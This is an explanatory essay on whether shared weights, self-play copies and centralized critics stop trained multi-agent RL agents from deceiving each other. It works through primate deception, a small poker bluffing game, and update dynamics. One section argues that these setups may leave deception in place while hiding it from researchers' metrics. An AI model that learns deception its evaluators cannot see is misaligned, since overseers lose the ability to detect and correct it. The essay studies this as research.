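# Shared weights, self-play copies and centralized critics as limits on deception between trained agents

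## What are shared weights, self-play and centralized critics, and why might they prevent deception?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each collecting rewards that depend partly on what the others do. Researchers use it to train teams of robots and programs that play poker or video games. In some of these settings, an agent can earn more by misleading another, for example by bluffing in poker. Biologists have long studied deception among animals, but their conclusions may not apply to trained agents, which are often connected in ways that rival animals rarely are.

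Two baboons have separate brains and separate histories, and nobody trains them using what both of them see. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, asked 115 primatologists for records of deception and received 75 candidate cases. Three years earlier, they had defined tactical deception as an act from an animal's normal repertoire, used rarely and outside its usual honest context, that another familiar individual is likely to misinterpret to the actor's advantage. In their example, a baboon being chased by an aggressor suddenly took up the alert posture baboons use when watching a predator or a neighbouring group, though neither was there. The aggressor stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

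One of their records, from the primatologist Hans Kummer, describes a female baboon who took 20 minutes to edge about two metres to a spot behind a rock, where she groomed a younger male. The group's leader often did not tolerate such grooming. From his resting place he could see her back and the top of her head, but not her arms or face. Kummer watched from a cliff above and could work out both what she was doing and what the leader was missing, but the leader had no access to what Kummer saw.

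Trained agents can be different. Two opponents may run on the same neural network (shared weights), and each may have learned only by playing copies of itself (self-play). During training, a piece of software called a centralized critic may also take in what every agent observes. It is unclear how much room these arrangements leave for deception, if deception means leading another agent to a false or less accurate belief, to the deceiver's advantage (some definitions are stricter).

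### Policies, actors and critics

The usual mathematical model is a game with private observations. At each step the environment is in some state, which covers everything: every card in the deck, every position on the field. Agent *i* receives only an observation oᵢ, picks an action aᵢ and collects a reward rᵢ, and the agents' actions together move the environment to its next state. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, write the agent's aim as the largest possible expected value of

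Rᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ

which is the sum of its rewards over time. The discount factor γ, normally a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rewards may differ from agent to agent, and in a contest one agent's gain is another's loss.

Only some games have private information. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts Go, where both players see every stone, with Texas Hold'em poker, where each player holds cards the others cannot see and has to reason about probabilities and bluffs.

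An agent's policy, π(aᵢ | hᵢ), is a rule that assigns a probability to each action aᵢ based on the agent's history hᵢ, which consists of its observations so far and usually its own past actions. The policy uses the history because a single observation rarely determines the state. In the systems discussed here, a neural network called the actor computes the policy. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters.

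Training also needs some way to tell good actions from bad ones, and final results alone are a noisy guide. A poker player can play a hand well and lose. Many methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect from a given situation. Write V for that estimate. After each action the training program computes

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

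Suppose the critic's estimate was 0.2, the action brought no immediate reward, the estimate for the next situation is 0.5, and γ is 1. Then δ is +0.3, which means the result was better than the critic estimated, so the program adjusts the actor's weights to make that action more probable in that situation. A negative δ makes it less probable. After training, the actor runs without the critic.

### The three setups

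Under shared weights, several agents use the same network parameters. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, explains that this speeds up learning because every agent's experience updates one network. The agents do not share observations or memory. With common weights θ, one agent acts on π(a | h₁; θ) and the other on π(a | h₂; θ), so they can behave differently because their histories, h₁ and h₂, differ. When agents have different jobs, researchers often add a role input to the observation to identify which agent the network is computing for. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this "agent indication" and prove that it allows a shared network to converge to optimal policies.

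In self-play, an agent's opponents are current or earlier copies of itself. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) distinguishes policy self-play, in which a policy trains directly against itself, from the looser algorithm self-play, in which the agents use the same learning algorithm but may learn quite different policies. Only policy self-play gives the agent a copy of itself as an opponent. It requires symmetrical roles, and observations from each agent's own point of view, so that one policy can play either role. The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached champion level this way in the 1990s.

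Under centralized training with decentralized execution, the learning algorithm may use any information during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. Amato notes that nobody seems to have defined the phrase formally, and takes it broadly enough to include shared weights. Its best-known form is the centralized critic, which receives every agent's observations, or the full state of the environment, while each actor receives only its own observations. Developers who train in a simulator have access to that information. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) points out that they can also discard the critic once the actors have finished learning.

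### Who sees what in a game of hide-and-seek

One well-known system, from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), combines all three setups. Its agents play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, with one to three hiders and one to three seekers among walls, ramps and movable boxes. Each game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40 percent, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earn 1 as long as no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite rewards.

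An agent's input includes the objects and other agents that are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. The simulator blanks out all other objects and agents, but the agent also receives readings from 30 range sensors spaced around its body. The input also includes each agent's team, so a single network can play both hider and seeker.

Now suppose that a hider stands behind a seeker that is facing the other way.

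| Network | What it receives at this moment | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, playing the hider | The hider's own position and memory, and the seeker's position and velocity | Every step, in training and afterwards |
| Actor, playing the seeker | The seeker's own position and memory, and whatever is in front of it; the hider's entry is blank | Every step, in training and afterwards |
| Critic | The full state, including both positions | Only when the training program computes changes to the weights |

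Both players use the same actor weights, but the seeker does not receive the hider's memory. Even in training games, the actors work from the masked input. The program uses the critic when it turns those games into weight changes, and no agent ever receives the critic's estimate as an observation.

These setups can be used separately, although a prominent system like this one combines them all. MADDPG, the method of Lowe and colleagues, uses centralized critics without shared weights. Each agent has its own actor and critic, so agents can have conflicting rewards. Independent PPO, which Amato describes, shares one actor and one critic among all agents, but the critic is not centralized because it receives only the history of the agent whose situation it is estimating.

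Self-play can also occur without shared weights or a centralized critic. For example, a poker agent can practise against a frozen copy of itself from last week, with a critic that receives only the agent's own cards. The agent's weights have changed since then, so it no longer shares them with its opponent. An agent playing its *current* copy does share weights with it by definition. But agents can also share weights without self-play, as when a team of warehouse robots runs on one network and has no opponent.

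So even a sound argument about shared weights would not apply to MADDPG, and we can't tell from hide-and-seek alone which setup causes its agents' behavior.

### Why deception might be impossible

The simplest argument that shared weights prevent deception is that a network cannot deceive itself. When two agents share weights, the same parameters produce both the deceiver's misleading act and the victim's reaction to it, so whatever they encode about when to mislead is also encoded on the victim's side. Deception also seems to bring the network no net reward. If a lone hider gains 1 by misleading a lone seeker, the seeker loses 1, and both results feed into changes to the same weights, so the total across the two roles is zero. On this argument, a shared network is like someone playing chess against herself, who cannot lay a trap and then walk into it unawares.

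Self-play suggests that a copy could resist deception because it has trained against the deceiver's strategy, an argument that would hold even if the two players' weights had drifted a little apart. The baboon's trick worked because watching the horizon nearly always means that something is there, and the pursuer reacted to the usual meaning. A copy need not make that mistake. Suppose half of a policy's stares are at an empty horizon. The copy has the same policy and has trained against that mixture of real and false alarms, so when it sees a stare, it can assign a 50% probability to something being there.

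Whiten and Byrne thought that familiarity restrains deception, because an animal that tricks the same victim too often is likely to give itself away. Agents in self-play can become far more familiar with each other than baboons in a troop, since an opponent may have met the same policy in millions of games. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent in policy self-play as learning both to exploit the weaknesses in its own play and to eliminate them. Falling for a trick is one such weakness, so continued training should also make the agent harder to deceive.

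A centralized critic might prevent deception because it receives the information that a deceiver hides from other agents. Suppose a seeker falls for a decoy and heads for the wrong side of the field. A critic limited to the seeker's own view cannot distinguish the decoy from the hider, so its value estimate stays high until the seeker arrives and finds nobody. A critic that receives the hider's true position gives a low estimate as soon as the seeker turns the wrong way. According to this argument, over enough updates the critic's estimates train the seeker's actor to stop responding to decoys, so the deceiver no longer gains anything by using them.

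A similar hope helped make such critics popular. According to Amato, MADDPG and another method of the same period spread the intuition that ground truth available during training can help agents cope with what they cannot observe. Amato disputes this for critics that receive the state but not the agents' histories.

### Why deception might only become harder to see

These setups might instead leave deception in place and remove the signs researchers would use to notice it, which would be more troubling than if the arguments simply failed.

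Baker and colleagues call reward, the measure most people would check first, insufficient in multi-agent settings because it can leave unclear whether the agents are improving evenly or have stagnated. If hiders discover a trick, their reward rises and the seekers' falls, but if the seekers then learn to cope, both rewards drift back towards their earlier levels. In a one-against-one contest, the average reward across the two sides stays at zero throughout. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far agents and objects moved, but found this ambiguous too, since it doesn't show the direction of movement.

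Self-play copies could also mask a deceptive habit. If the seekers have learned to ignore a certain decoy most of the time, a researcher who counts successful deceptions will find few, even though the hiders' policy may still produce the decoy. With shared weights, a researcher who examines the network finds one set of parameters that plays both roles, with no separate deceiver to compare with an honest agent. A centralized critic may give false reassurance, because its estimates can be accurate thanks to the full state, which the actors that developers go on to use have never received.

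Researchers can use cross-play, in which an agent meets opponents from other training runs, to test whether training against copies removes deception or only teaches the copies not to fall for it. In the first case, the agent's policy should contain little that would mislead these opponents. In the second, the agent should deceive them easily.

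## What can a copy that knows the deceiver's policy still get wrong?

The claim that a network cannot deceive itself conflates three things a copy might share with the deceiver, namely its weights, its policy and its private information. Someone who plays chess against herself has all three, because she remembers what she was planning for the other side. Two copies of a network may share only the weights, which does not ensure that one knows how often the other bluffs. Even a copy that knows this may be unable to tell whether it is facing a bluff now if it lacks the other's private information.

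A very small poker game lets us put numbers on the difference.

### The betting game

Each of two players puts 1 into the pot. Player 1 looks at a card, which is High or Low with equal probability, and player 2 does not see it. Player 1 then either checks, which ends the hand, or bets 1 more. After a bet, player 2 can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1, and then the card decides who wins. The table gives player 1's winnings, and player 2 gets the opposite.

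| Player 1's card | Check | Bet, and player 2 folds | Bet, and player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Low | −1 | +1 | −2 |

*A simple Poker game*, a machine-readable description of a game with these payoffs, credits the game to Myerson (1991). *Stripped-Down Poker* (Reiley, Urbancic and Walker, 2008) presents a similarly simplified game for teaching students about bluffing and Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

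Player 1 always bets with High, because betting is never worse than checking and is better whenever player 2 might call. It is harder to decide how often to bet with Low, which is a bluff because a player holding High would also bet. Player 1 bets with Low with probability b, and player 2 calls a bet with probability c.

Player 1 averages 0 whether it never bluffs or always bluffs. If it never bluffs, it bets only with High, so player 2 folds to every bet. Player 1 then wins 1 with High and loses 1 with Low. If it always bluffs, player 2 learns nothing about the card from a bet and calls every time, because calling breaks even on average while folding loses 1.

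To find the equilibrium, start with player 2. Let p be the probability that the card is High after a bet. Folding gives player 2 −1, and calling gives

−2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p

so the two choices are equally good when p = 3/4. Bayes's rule connects p to the bluffing rate:

p = (1/2) / (1/2 + b/2) = 1 / (1 + b)

This equals 3/4 when b = 1/3. Now suppose player 1 holds Low. Checking gives −1, and bluffing gives

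(1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c

which also equals −1 when c = 2/3. In equilibrium, then, player 1 always bets High and bluffs with a third of its Low cards, and player 2 calls two-thirds of all bets. Other bluffing rates are unstable. If player 1 bluffed less often, player 2 would fold to every bet, and player 1 would then do better to bluff every time. If player 1 bluffed more often, player 2 would always call, and player 1 would do better never to bluff.

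Over 18 hands that match these probabilities exactly, the results are as follows.

| Card and play | Hands | Player 1's result per hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, bet, call | 6 | +2 | +12 |
| High, bet, fold | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Low, bluff, call | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Low, bluff, fold | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Low, check | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| All hands | 18 | +1/3 on average | +6 |

The three bluffs lose 3 in total, the same as three checks would have lost. Player 1 gains on its High cards, winning 15 with them instead of the 9 it would win if it never bluffed, because player 2 now has a reason to call.

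Player 1 could announce this policy in advance and still average 1/3, because player 2 loses the same amount on average whether it calls or folds against a bluffing rate of 1/3. If player 2 knows the bluffing rate b and makes its best reply, player 1 averages b when b is at most 1/3 and (1 − b)/2 when b is higher. Player 1's average is therefore highest at b = 1/3, where it equals 1/3.

### Sharing weights without knowing the policy

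A program could play both roles using three stored probabilities: 1 for betting with High, 1/3 for betting with Low, and 2/3 for calling. A role input and an observation determine which one it uses. The two players share all three weights, but the program uses only the calling rate to compute player 2's move. The bluffing rate of 1/3 is in the same memory but doesn't affect that move.

Now suppose somebody changes the bluffing rate from 1/3 to 1, so that player 1 bets every hand. Player 2's best reply would be to call every time, which would cut player 1's average to 0. But player 2 still calls only 2/3 of bets, even though the players share the altered number, so player 1 goes on averaging 1/3.

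In most networks, the same weights contribute to both roles, and something the network learns in one role, such as how strong a card is, may help it in the other. Further training might also move the calling rate towards a good reply, though that depends on the training gradients. But sharing weights does not by itself make the network work out, when it plays as player 2, what it would do as player 1.

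A network could arrive at a calling rate of 2/3 by applying Bayes's rule, or by trial and error over millions of hands without representing the bluffing rate anywhere. Its play will look the same either way as long as the bluffing rate doesn't change. A reasonable test of whether the copy "knows" the policy is whether it acts as well as a player who was given the probabilities and used them correctly.

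A copy could pass that test by simulation. It has the weights, so it could run the network in player 1's role, once with a High card and once with a Low one, and obtain both betting probabilities exactly. It would find that player 1 always bets with High and sometimes bets with Low, so after a bet both cards remain possible. Even a perfect copy of player 1 cannot determine the card from the weights, because the card came from the deck. A centralized critic may receive the card during training, but player 2's actor does not.

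In formal models of deception, the victim often knows the deceiver's policy from the start. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, assume that everything about the game is common knowledge except the true state, which only the deceiver sees. They still find ranges of states in which the deceiver can conceal the true one.

### The hidden random draw

Player 1 bluffs with a third of its Low cards, so it needs a random draw to decide when to bluff. Player 2 sees neither the result of that draw nor player 1's card.

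Suppose player 2 could see the draw but still not the card. On a third of hands, the draw would make player 1 bluff if it held Low. Player 1 would then bet with either card, so player 2 would learn nothing from the bet and would call. On the remaining hands, player 1 would bet only with High, and player 2 would fold to a bet. Player 1 would average 0 in both cases. Switching to another policy would not recover the loss, because once player 2 sees the draw, every policy amounts to a fixed rule that player 2 knows, and no fixed rule earns more than 0 against the best reply.

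| What player 2 goes by | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|
| A mistaken belief that every bet means High | 1 |
| Player 1's policy | 1/3 |
| Player 1's policy and its random draw | 0 |
| The card itself | 0 |

If player 2 thinks that every bet is honest, it folds every time, so player 1 can bet every hand and win 1 on each. Learning player 1's policy cuts that loss by two-thirds, but player 2 can avoid the rest only by knowing the hidden information.

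The table also suggests that copies could become harder to deceive if they share random numbers. If two copies run in one program and player 2 can predict the random numbers that player 1 uses, player 1 no longer gains by bluffing, even though the card is still hidden. Identical weights alone would not cause this, because the copies can draw their random numbers separately.

### Right on average, wrong in the bluffed hand

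Before player 1 acts, player 2 assigns a probability of 1/2 to High. After a bet, a player 2 who knows the policy raises this to 3/4, and after a check lowers it to 0. Player 1 bets on two-thirds of hands, so player 2's average belief in High is

(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/2

which is where it started. The same holds for any policy that player 2 knows and updates on correctly:

Σₐ P(a) × P(High | a) = P(High)

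where the sum runs over player 1's possible actions a. Player 1 can choose how to spread player 2's beliefs around 1/2 but cannot shift their average.

Player 2 also learns something from watching player 1. On average, the probability it assigns to the actual card rises from 1/2 to 3/4. When the card is High, this probability always ends at 3/4. When the card is Low, it ends at 1 if player 1 checks, which happens two-thirds of the time, and at 1/4 if player 1 bluffs, so the average is again 3/4.

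In every bluffed hand, the card is Low, but player 2's belief that it is High rises from 1/2 to 3/4. This happens in one hand in six overall. Player 2 may know that exactly a quarter of the bets it sees are bluffs and still be unable to tell which ones.

Player 2 can't protect itself by ignoring bets. If it always called, player 1 would stop bluffing, bet only with High, and average 1/2. If it always folded, player 1 would bet with every card and average 1. Both are worse for player 2 than losing 1/3. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, describes a similar problem in games with costless messages. A rational receiver is not misled "on average" and knows that some messages will lead it to a worse decision, but it would still rather listen than ignore them all.

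Player 2 may still be harmed by bluffs it has already allowed for. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a predator that copies the mating signal of its prey, and asks whether the signal is still deceptive once the prey has "priced in" the predators. If mates and predators are equally likely to send the signal, it favours neither explanation, and a prey animal that has adapted no longer updates in the wrong direction.

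Player 2 allows for bluffs in the betting game too, but with a different result. Player 1 bets three times as often with High as with Low, so a bet remains evidence for High. Allowing for bluffs lowers player 2's belief in High after a bet from 1 to 3/4, which is still above the 1/2 it held before the bet. A bluff works because most bets are honest. It would stop moving player 2's belief only if player 1 bet with every Low card, and then bluffing would no longer earn anything.

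The same gap appears with the copy that knows half of all stares at the horizon are false alarms. Suppose predators are rare, and the copy puts the chance of one at 1% before the stare. A false alarm still raises its belief to 50%, perhaps enough to make it stop and look.

### Does a bluff count as deception if the victim expects it?

Game theorists disagree about whether bluffing in the betting game's equilibrium is deception. Some say deception requires the victim to err systematically, which doesn't happen in equilibrium. Others count any bluffed hand as deception.

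Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, take the stricter view. They define deception as choosing actions to induce erroneous inferences and then taking advantage of them. One of their examples uses the popular idea that liars avoid eye contact. To put numbers on it, suppose that half of all people are manipulative, and that manipulative people can gain from a stranger's trust in one encounter out of five. Honest people always make eye contact. Manipulative people find it mildly unpleasant, so they do it only when they have something to gain.

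An observer who knows only the overall averages has seen honest people make eye contact every time and manipulative people 20% of the time. After eye contact, the observer therefore puts the probability that someone is honest at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 5/6

But everybody makes eye contact in the encounters where trust matters, and the correct probability is still 1/2. The observer makes this mistake every time, in the same direction.

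Player 2's belief of 3/4 is different, since three-quarters of the bets it sees do come from High cards. Ettinger and Jehiel say nobody can deceive an agent who perfectly understands its opponent's strategy. The deceived agents in their model have what the published version, *A Theory of Deception* (2010), calls "coarse knowledge" of that strategy, which means they know its correct averages over situations they fail to tell apart.

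Such mistakes can lead to large losses outside card games too. Sobel describes another of their examples, in which two players, Row and Column, play a simple game twice. Half of the Row players are rational and half reason coarsely. Both kinds open with the same move, so Column can't tell them apart from the opening, but the rational kind switches in the second round. Column lumps the two rounds together and thinks that a rational Row makes the opening move half the time. After seeing that move, Column puts the probability of facing the coarse kind at 2/3 when it should be 1/2. Column therefore expects the same move again and loses 7 to a rational Row, when its other choice would have lost nothing.

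*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) also relies on players with limited reasoning. Before D-Day, the Allies set up a fake invasion army, and the Germans concentrated on defending Calais while the Allies landed in Normandy. In equilibrium, an enemy should ignore a signal that is so easy to fake. Crawford's model therefore includes players who take messages at face value or reason only a few steps beyond that. In some of its main cases, rational players exploit these players without being fooled themselves.

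There is a good case for this definition. We don't usually call a forecast of a 75% chance of rain a mistake when the day stays dry, and player 2's belief after a bet is equally well founded. Ettinger and Jehiel add that manipulative agents in a standard signalling equilibrium gain nothing from misleading, because they are indifferent between misleading and not misleading. This is true of each bluff in the betting game, since bluffing and checking both average −1.

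The second point seems weaker, though, because whether the deceiver has an advantage depends on the comparison. Player 1 gains nothing by bluffing *in this hand*, but it gains 1/3 per hand by having a policy that bluffs rather than one that never does.

### The case for counting bluffs

Sobel defines a sender's action as deceptive if another available action would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, the beliefs that the deceptive action produces must be a mixture of the beliefs that the other action would produce and beliefs that assign the truth zero probability.

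If player 1 holds Low, checking would make player 2 certain of Low, while betting leaves player 2 only 25% sure of it. The belief after the bet is a mixture of one part certainty in Low and three parts certainty in High, so the bet is deceptive. Betting with High also leaves player 2 unsure, but it isn't deceptive, because checking would have made player 2 wrongly certain of Low.

Sobel calls a deceptive action a bluff if the sender would have acted differently had the receiver known the truth. Player 1's bet with a Low card is a bluff by this definition, because if the card were exposed, betting would lose 2 and checking only 1. In two-player zero-sum games, Sobel expects bluffing in nearly every equilibrium in which the informed player randomizes.

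*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) also finds deception in equilibrium between players who update correctly. In its model, the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong, and no equilibrium is fully honest. In some equilibria, the receiver learns something from the message but remains uncertain, as player 2 does after a bet.

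The dispute is partly about what makes a belief false. Sobel quotes the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who write that false beliefs are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". Sobel points out that they call a belief false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the players' strategies. He instead compares the belief with the actual state.

The wider definition also has problems. By Sobel's standard, telling part of the truth is deceptive if the sender could have told all of it, even when the receiver ends up better informed than before. Comparing the receiver's new belief with its earlier one would avoid this, but Sobel rejects that test because it can blame a sender whose message had no effect. Signalling theorists also disagree. If no message can change the receiver's belief, Sobel finds no deception, whereas Zhang and Zhu call a receiver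 "deceivable" over a range of states that all produce the same message. The bluff in the betting game avoids these difficulties because it leaves player 2 further from the truth than a check or no information would.

For trained agents, the wider definition seems more useful. Suppose player 1 learns the equilibrium policy and then meets a newcomer who believes every bet. Under the strict definition, player 1's bluffs now become deceptive, although nothing about player 1 has changed. A researcher studying what an agent has learned would want to know about the bluffs before the newcomer arrives. The wider definition also fits ordinary usage, since most people would call a poker bluff an attempt to deceive.

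But copies may be able to avoid the type of error that the strict definition describes. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) argues that people in complex environments rely on aggregate statistics because they can't gather enough evidence to correct every possible mistake. Agents in self-play can gather far more evidence. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) jokes that with enough "stationary repetition, even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium", and says that strategic thinking matters when players meet in a new setting.

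The "stationary" condition matters because in self-play the opponent's policy keeps changing during training. Large games also contain situations that rarely come up even in millions of matches. A network may respond to one of these as it would to a more common situation that looks similar, which is the mistake the observer makes about eye contact. So a copy that has trained against the deceiver may still not know its policy in every situation.

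People make such mistakes. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had subjects play a game in which a sender reports to a receiver over several periods, one of which counts more than the others. About a quarter of the time, senders with bad intentions told the truth until the key period and then lied. This strategy earned more than the others they observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious in the key period. The results fit a model in which three-quarters of subjects reason coarsely.

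Accurate knowledge of the deceiver's policy is therefore enough to protect a copy from deception under the strict definition, but under the wider one the copy must also be able to find out what the deceiver is hiding.

### When nothing is hidden

Suppose player 1 has to play with its card face up. Player 2 folds when player 1 bets with a High card and calls when it bets with a Low card. A bluff now always loses 2, so player 1 checks its Low cards and averages 0. Knowing player 1's policy would not help player 2, because it can already see the card it would otherwise have to infer from the bet.

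Sobel states the general result that deception cannot occur in the equilibrium of a game with perfect information, where the receiver knows whatever the sender knows. Chess and Go are such games.

Even in a game without private cards, a copy that knows its opponent's policy may have to move without knowing what the opponent has chosen. In rock-paper-scissors, a copy may know that its opponent plays each option a third of the time, but it can't predict the next throw, and both players choose at the same moment. In chess, a player might also choose between two openings at random, but the opponent sees the move before replying.

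A chess player can still set a trap, for example by offering a piece that looks free to take. The trap works on an opponent who looks two moves ahead when the danger is three moves away. That opponent can see the whole board but has a false belief about the position. A copy that worked through the consequences correctly would see why the piece was offered and would not take it.

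## Can one set of weights produce agents with opposed aims?

One set of weights can control two agents that work against each other, because the network runs separately for each agent, using that agent's role input, observations and memory. In a hand of the betting game, only the bet passes from player 1's run to player 2's.

Even a single weight can make two agents do opposite things. Suppose the role input r is +1 for a seeker and −1 for a hider, d is the direction of the opponent (+1 for right, −1 for left), and the network computes

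movement = w × r × d

With w = 1, the seeker moves towards the hider and the hider moves away from the seeker.

In language models, the role input is usually text. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of several games, including Kuhn Poker, a three-card game slightly larger than the betting game. Instructions at the start of the model's input specify which player it is.

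### What a role input makes possible

Terry and colleagues start their proof about role inputs with games in which no two agents can receive the same observation. In such a game, a single policy can reproduce any collection of policies, because each observation identifies the agent whose policy it should follow. Most games don't meet this condition, but attaching the agent's number to every observation makes any game meet it. So if two separate policies could play hider and seeker optimally, one policy with a role input could too.

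This shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. In the same paper's experiments on the Atari game Pong, the only competitive game tested, the ten best training configurations all used some form of role input. The best of them still averaged −18.5 against the game's built-in opponent, on a scale where −21 means losing every point.

The betting game doesn't need a role input, since player 1 sees a card and player 2 sees a bet. Role inputs matter when agents in different roles can see the same thing. In a game where one crew member is secretly an impostor, for example, if the impostor and an honest crew member see the same room, a network that doesn't receive the role has to produce the same output for both.

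*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of role inputs in two small cooperative games. The Specialisation Game rewards agents for choosing different actions, and the Synchronisation Game for choosing the same one. The table gives average rewards.

| Game and number of agents | Separate networks | Shared, no role input | Shared, with role input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation, 2 agents | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
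| Specialisation, 16 agents | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Synchronisation, 2 agents | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Synchronisation, 16 agents | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Without a role input, the shared network matched actions perfectly but varied them poorly. Adding the role input helped it vary them, but it still did far worse than separate networks.

### The self-play update

Ordinary self-play does not train a network on its total reward across the two roles, which is zero in a contest. The claim that a network gains nothing by deceiving itself depends on that total.

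Write J₁ and J₂ for the two players' expected returns. Let θ₁ stand for the weights as player 1 uses them and θ₂ for the weights as player 2 uses them. Under sharing these are the same numbers, but the two names let us track whose actions a change works through. A small change to the weights affects the total return in four ways:

Effects on the acting player's own return: ∂J₁/∂θ₁ + ∂J₂/∂θ₂

Effects on the opponent's return: ∂J₂/∂θ₁ + ∂J₁/∂θ₂

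In a zero-sum game, J₂ = −J₁, so the four terms always sum to zero. A program written to maximise the total return would never change the weights.

Ordinary self-play counts an action's effect on the acting player's own return and omits its effect on the opponent's. In the update that Liu and colleagues write out, the program finds, for each turn, the direction of change in the weights that would make the chosen action more probable, and multiplies it by the final return of the player who took that action. If player 1 bluffs and wins 1, the program makes bluffing more probable. Player 2's loss of 1 makes its own choice to fold less probable, but does not count against the bluff. The update has no term that would create a common interest between the players, of the kind that clones in nature may have because they share genes.

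*Breaking the mold* (2024), a paper on shared networks whose agents have different jobs, derives an update that includes the omitted terms. In that update, each agent's return multiplies the gradients for both agents' actions. In a zero-sum game, the two returns would cancel and the weights would not change.

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove that reward-based updates cancel out in one kind of self-play. Their language model reads a table of payoffs and writes a single response containing a strategy for each player. If the program scores this response once as player 1, with reward r, and once as player 2, with reward −r, and compares both scores with the same group average, the two scores push the probability of the same text up and down by equal amounts. The reward-based part of the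 update is then exactly zero. They note that the result does not cover self-play with separate policy copies or separate averages for the two roles. In the betting game, only player 1 can bluff and only player 2 can call, so the two roles have no shared response whose updates could cancel.

The *SPIRAL* results fit this account. Throughout training, the model's win rate against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. Yet training only on Kuhn Poker raised the model's win rate in poker games against an outside opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 21.5% to 48.5%.

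Opposed aims can still make training unstable. Training programs usually score an action by its return minus a baseline, which is the expected return. In the betting game's equilibrium, player 1 averages 1/3 and player 2 averages −1/3. With a single baseline of 0, player 1's actions look good on average and player 2's look bad, whatever they do. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline for each role. With separate baselines, the model's score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%. Without them, the score fell from 44% to 40%, and the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

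*Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains language models for social games, describes the update under a single baseline as biased. Strictly, a baseline that doesn't depend on the action adds noise without changing the average update, as *GameSmith* (2026) points out for its own method. *GameSmith* also trains a language model against a copy of itself and uses a different expected return for each seat.

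### The update in the betting game

With bluffing rate b and calling rate c, player 1's average winnings are

J₁ = (2b + c − 3bc) / 2

and player 2's are the negative of that. If the program stores b and c as two weights, the self-play update pushes each one in proportion to

∂J₁/∂b = (2 − 3c) / 2

∂J₂/∂c = (3b − 1) / 2

Training therefore reinforces bluffing while player 2 calls less than two-thirds of bets and reinforces calling once player 1 bluffs with more than a third of its Low cards. Both effects are zero only at the equilibrium. A network that starts out honest (b = 0) will learn to bluff as soon as its own calling rate is below 2/3.

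Suppose b is 0.1 and c is 0.5.

| Change | Effect on player 1's return | Effect on player 2's return |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff more often | +0.25 (used) | −0.25 (omitted) |
| Call more often | +0.35 (omitted) | −0.35 (used) |

The four effects sum to zero. Self-play uses two of them, which make the network bluff more and call less, even though the extra bluffs hurt its own copy.

### Why the rates circle the equilibrium

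Suppose the network begins by bluffing rarely and calling rarely. Bluffing is profitable, so the bluffing rate b rises. Once b passes 1/3, calling becomes profitable and the calling rate c rises. Once c passes 2/3, bluffs lose money and b falls. When b drops below 1/3, c falls, which brings the network back to where it started.

The rates differ from their equilibrium values by x = b − 1/3 and y = c − 2/3. The push on b is −3y/2 and the push on c is 3x/2. The combined push is at right angles to the line between the current rates and the equilibrium, so with very small steps x² + y² stays constant and the rates move in a circle. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) finds that under this kind of learning, the players' strategies either follow an ellipse or diverge, as long as no probability reaches 0 or 1.

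With steps of a fixed size, the rates spiral outward until they reach a limit of 0 or 1, because each step follows a straight line and ends slightly outside the circle. If the program multiplies the pushes by 0.1 at every step, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 1.1% per step. One trip round takes about 42 steps and leaves the rates roughly 60% further away. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) describes the same outward drift when both players update at once, and finds cycles when they take turns. A program that trains a shared network on both roles in one step updates both players at once.

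Real networks set their action probabilities indirectly, through many weights. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies this kind of indirect control in zero-sum games with two strategies per player. It still finds cycles from suitable starting points, and compares them to the swing of an ideal pendulum. However, its two players have separate parameters, and practical training methods often add corrections that pull the strategies towards the centre of the cycle.

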